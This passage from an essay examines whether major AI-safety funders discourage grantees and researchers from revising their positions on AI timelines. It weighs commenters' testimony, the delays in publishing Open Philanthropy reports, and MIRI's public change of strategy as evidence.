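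Several people disputed Yudkowsky's account. One said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than he claimed, and that many of its staff had expected both. Another described a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers at an Oxford institute gave median dates ranging from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These replies weaken the charge that everyone in these circles expected a long wait, but they don't show what grant officers told applicants.

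Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction Yudkowsky favored, but he still held the original estimates against the funder that employed them. He was angry that it had been wrong while controlling so much money. He would presumably have criticized the funder more harshly if it had kept its old estimates, so his criticism gave it no reason to keep them.

The post also didn't lead to any visible loss or retaliation. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, not long after Yudkowsky published it. That counts against the idea that Moskovitz uses his funding to punish every critic. But MIRI is one of the best-known groups in the field and already had other donors, so a three-person project might not expect the same tolerance.

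Changes in what a funder will support are harder to contest. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Open Philanthropy invited other donors to back areas and organizations that Good Ventures "is not well-positioned to support". Because the stated reason concerns the donor, an excluded organization has no argument to rebut, and hoping for another grant discourages it from complaining.

Other funders could refuse to co-operate with Coefficient Giving, but none is large enough to hurt it much. Staff could resign, as they could anywhere. The identifiable harms from the dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs are the hours people spent answering Yudkowsky and perhaps some damage to its reputation among possible recruits. A second funder of equal size would change this more than any amount of criticism, because a grantee that lost one funder could apply to the other.

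### What insiders have said about holding back

The clearest testimony about concealment comes from a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who described a private talk in 2018. According to the commenter, about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers said they wanted to take short AI timelines seriously, but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.

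Their public position therefore lagged behind their private one, as audience cost theory predicts. In this account, however, the lag arose because they feared that listeners would act on the new view, not because anyone worried about looking inconsistent.

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy published a report on how quickly AI might improve once it could automate research. A cynic could also suspect that the funder had held this report back until short timelines became respectable. Someone who had worked on it replied that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that its author, Tom Davidson, had spent the following year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results, which explains most of the delay. The same person said that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT came out. Another commenter attributed such gaps between a nearly final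 draft and publication to the slow expert review that these reports went through.

In a comment on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that his median had moved to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, but that it was "too late to rewrite the whole thing". The authors disclosed in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later than the story's timeline. Kokotajlo kept the earlier date to avoid months of rewriting, but to outsiders that can look like reluctance to back down.

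A reader quoted in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* made a similar guess about Carlsmith's and Cotra's revised estimates, pointing out that they had moved in the same direction as opinion around them. Either honest learning or a wish to avoid sounding extreme would produce that pattern. The reader claimed no inside knowledge and did not accuse Carlsmith or Cotra of deceit. Cotra attributed her own revision largely to thinking and talking about the subject more.

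MIRI's behavior is better evidence than any of these comments, because MIRI said publicly that it might lose its funders and changed course anyway. Its announcement also included a dissent from a team member who argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength. But MIRI had enough money to last two years. A group with enough for only three months might have chosen differently, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

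The lack of other testimony, like the missing records of old crises, is weak evidence either way. A director who kept an outdated position to please a donor would be unlikely to admit it, since doing so would embarrass them both, and groups with nothing to fear would be silent too.

The evidence also has a selection problem, because the groups that most feared reversing their position never did so. None of it comes from a systematic study. Such a study would list groups that had reconsidered a position, including those that decided to keep it, and compare their later funding with that of similar groups that had held the new position all along. It could also question former employees confidentially, since they no longer depend on the donors they might offend.
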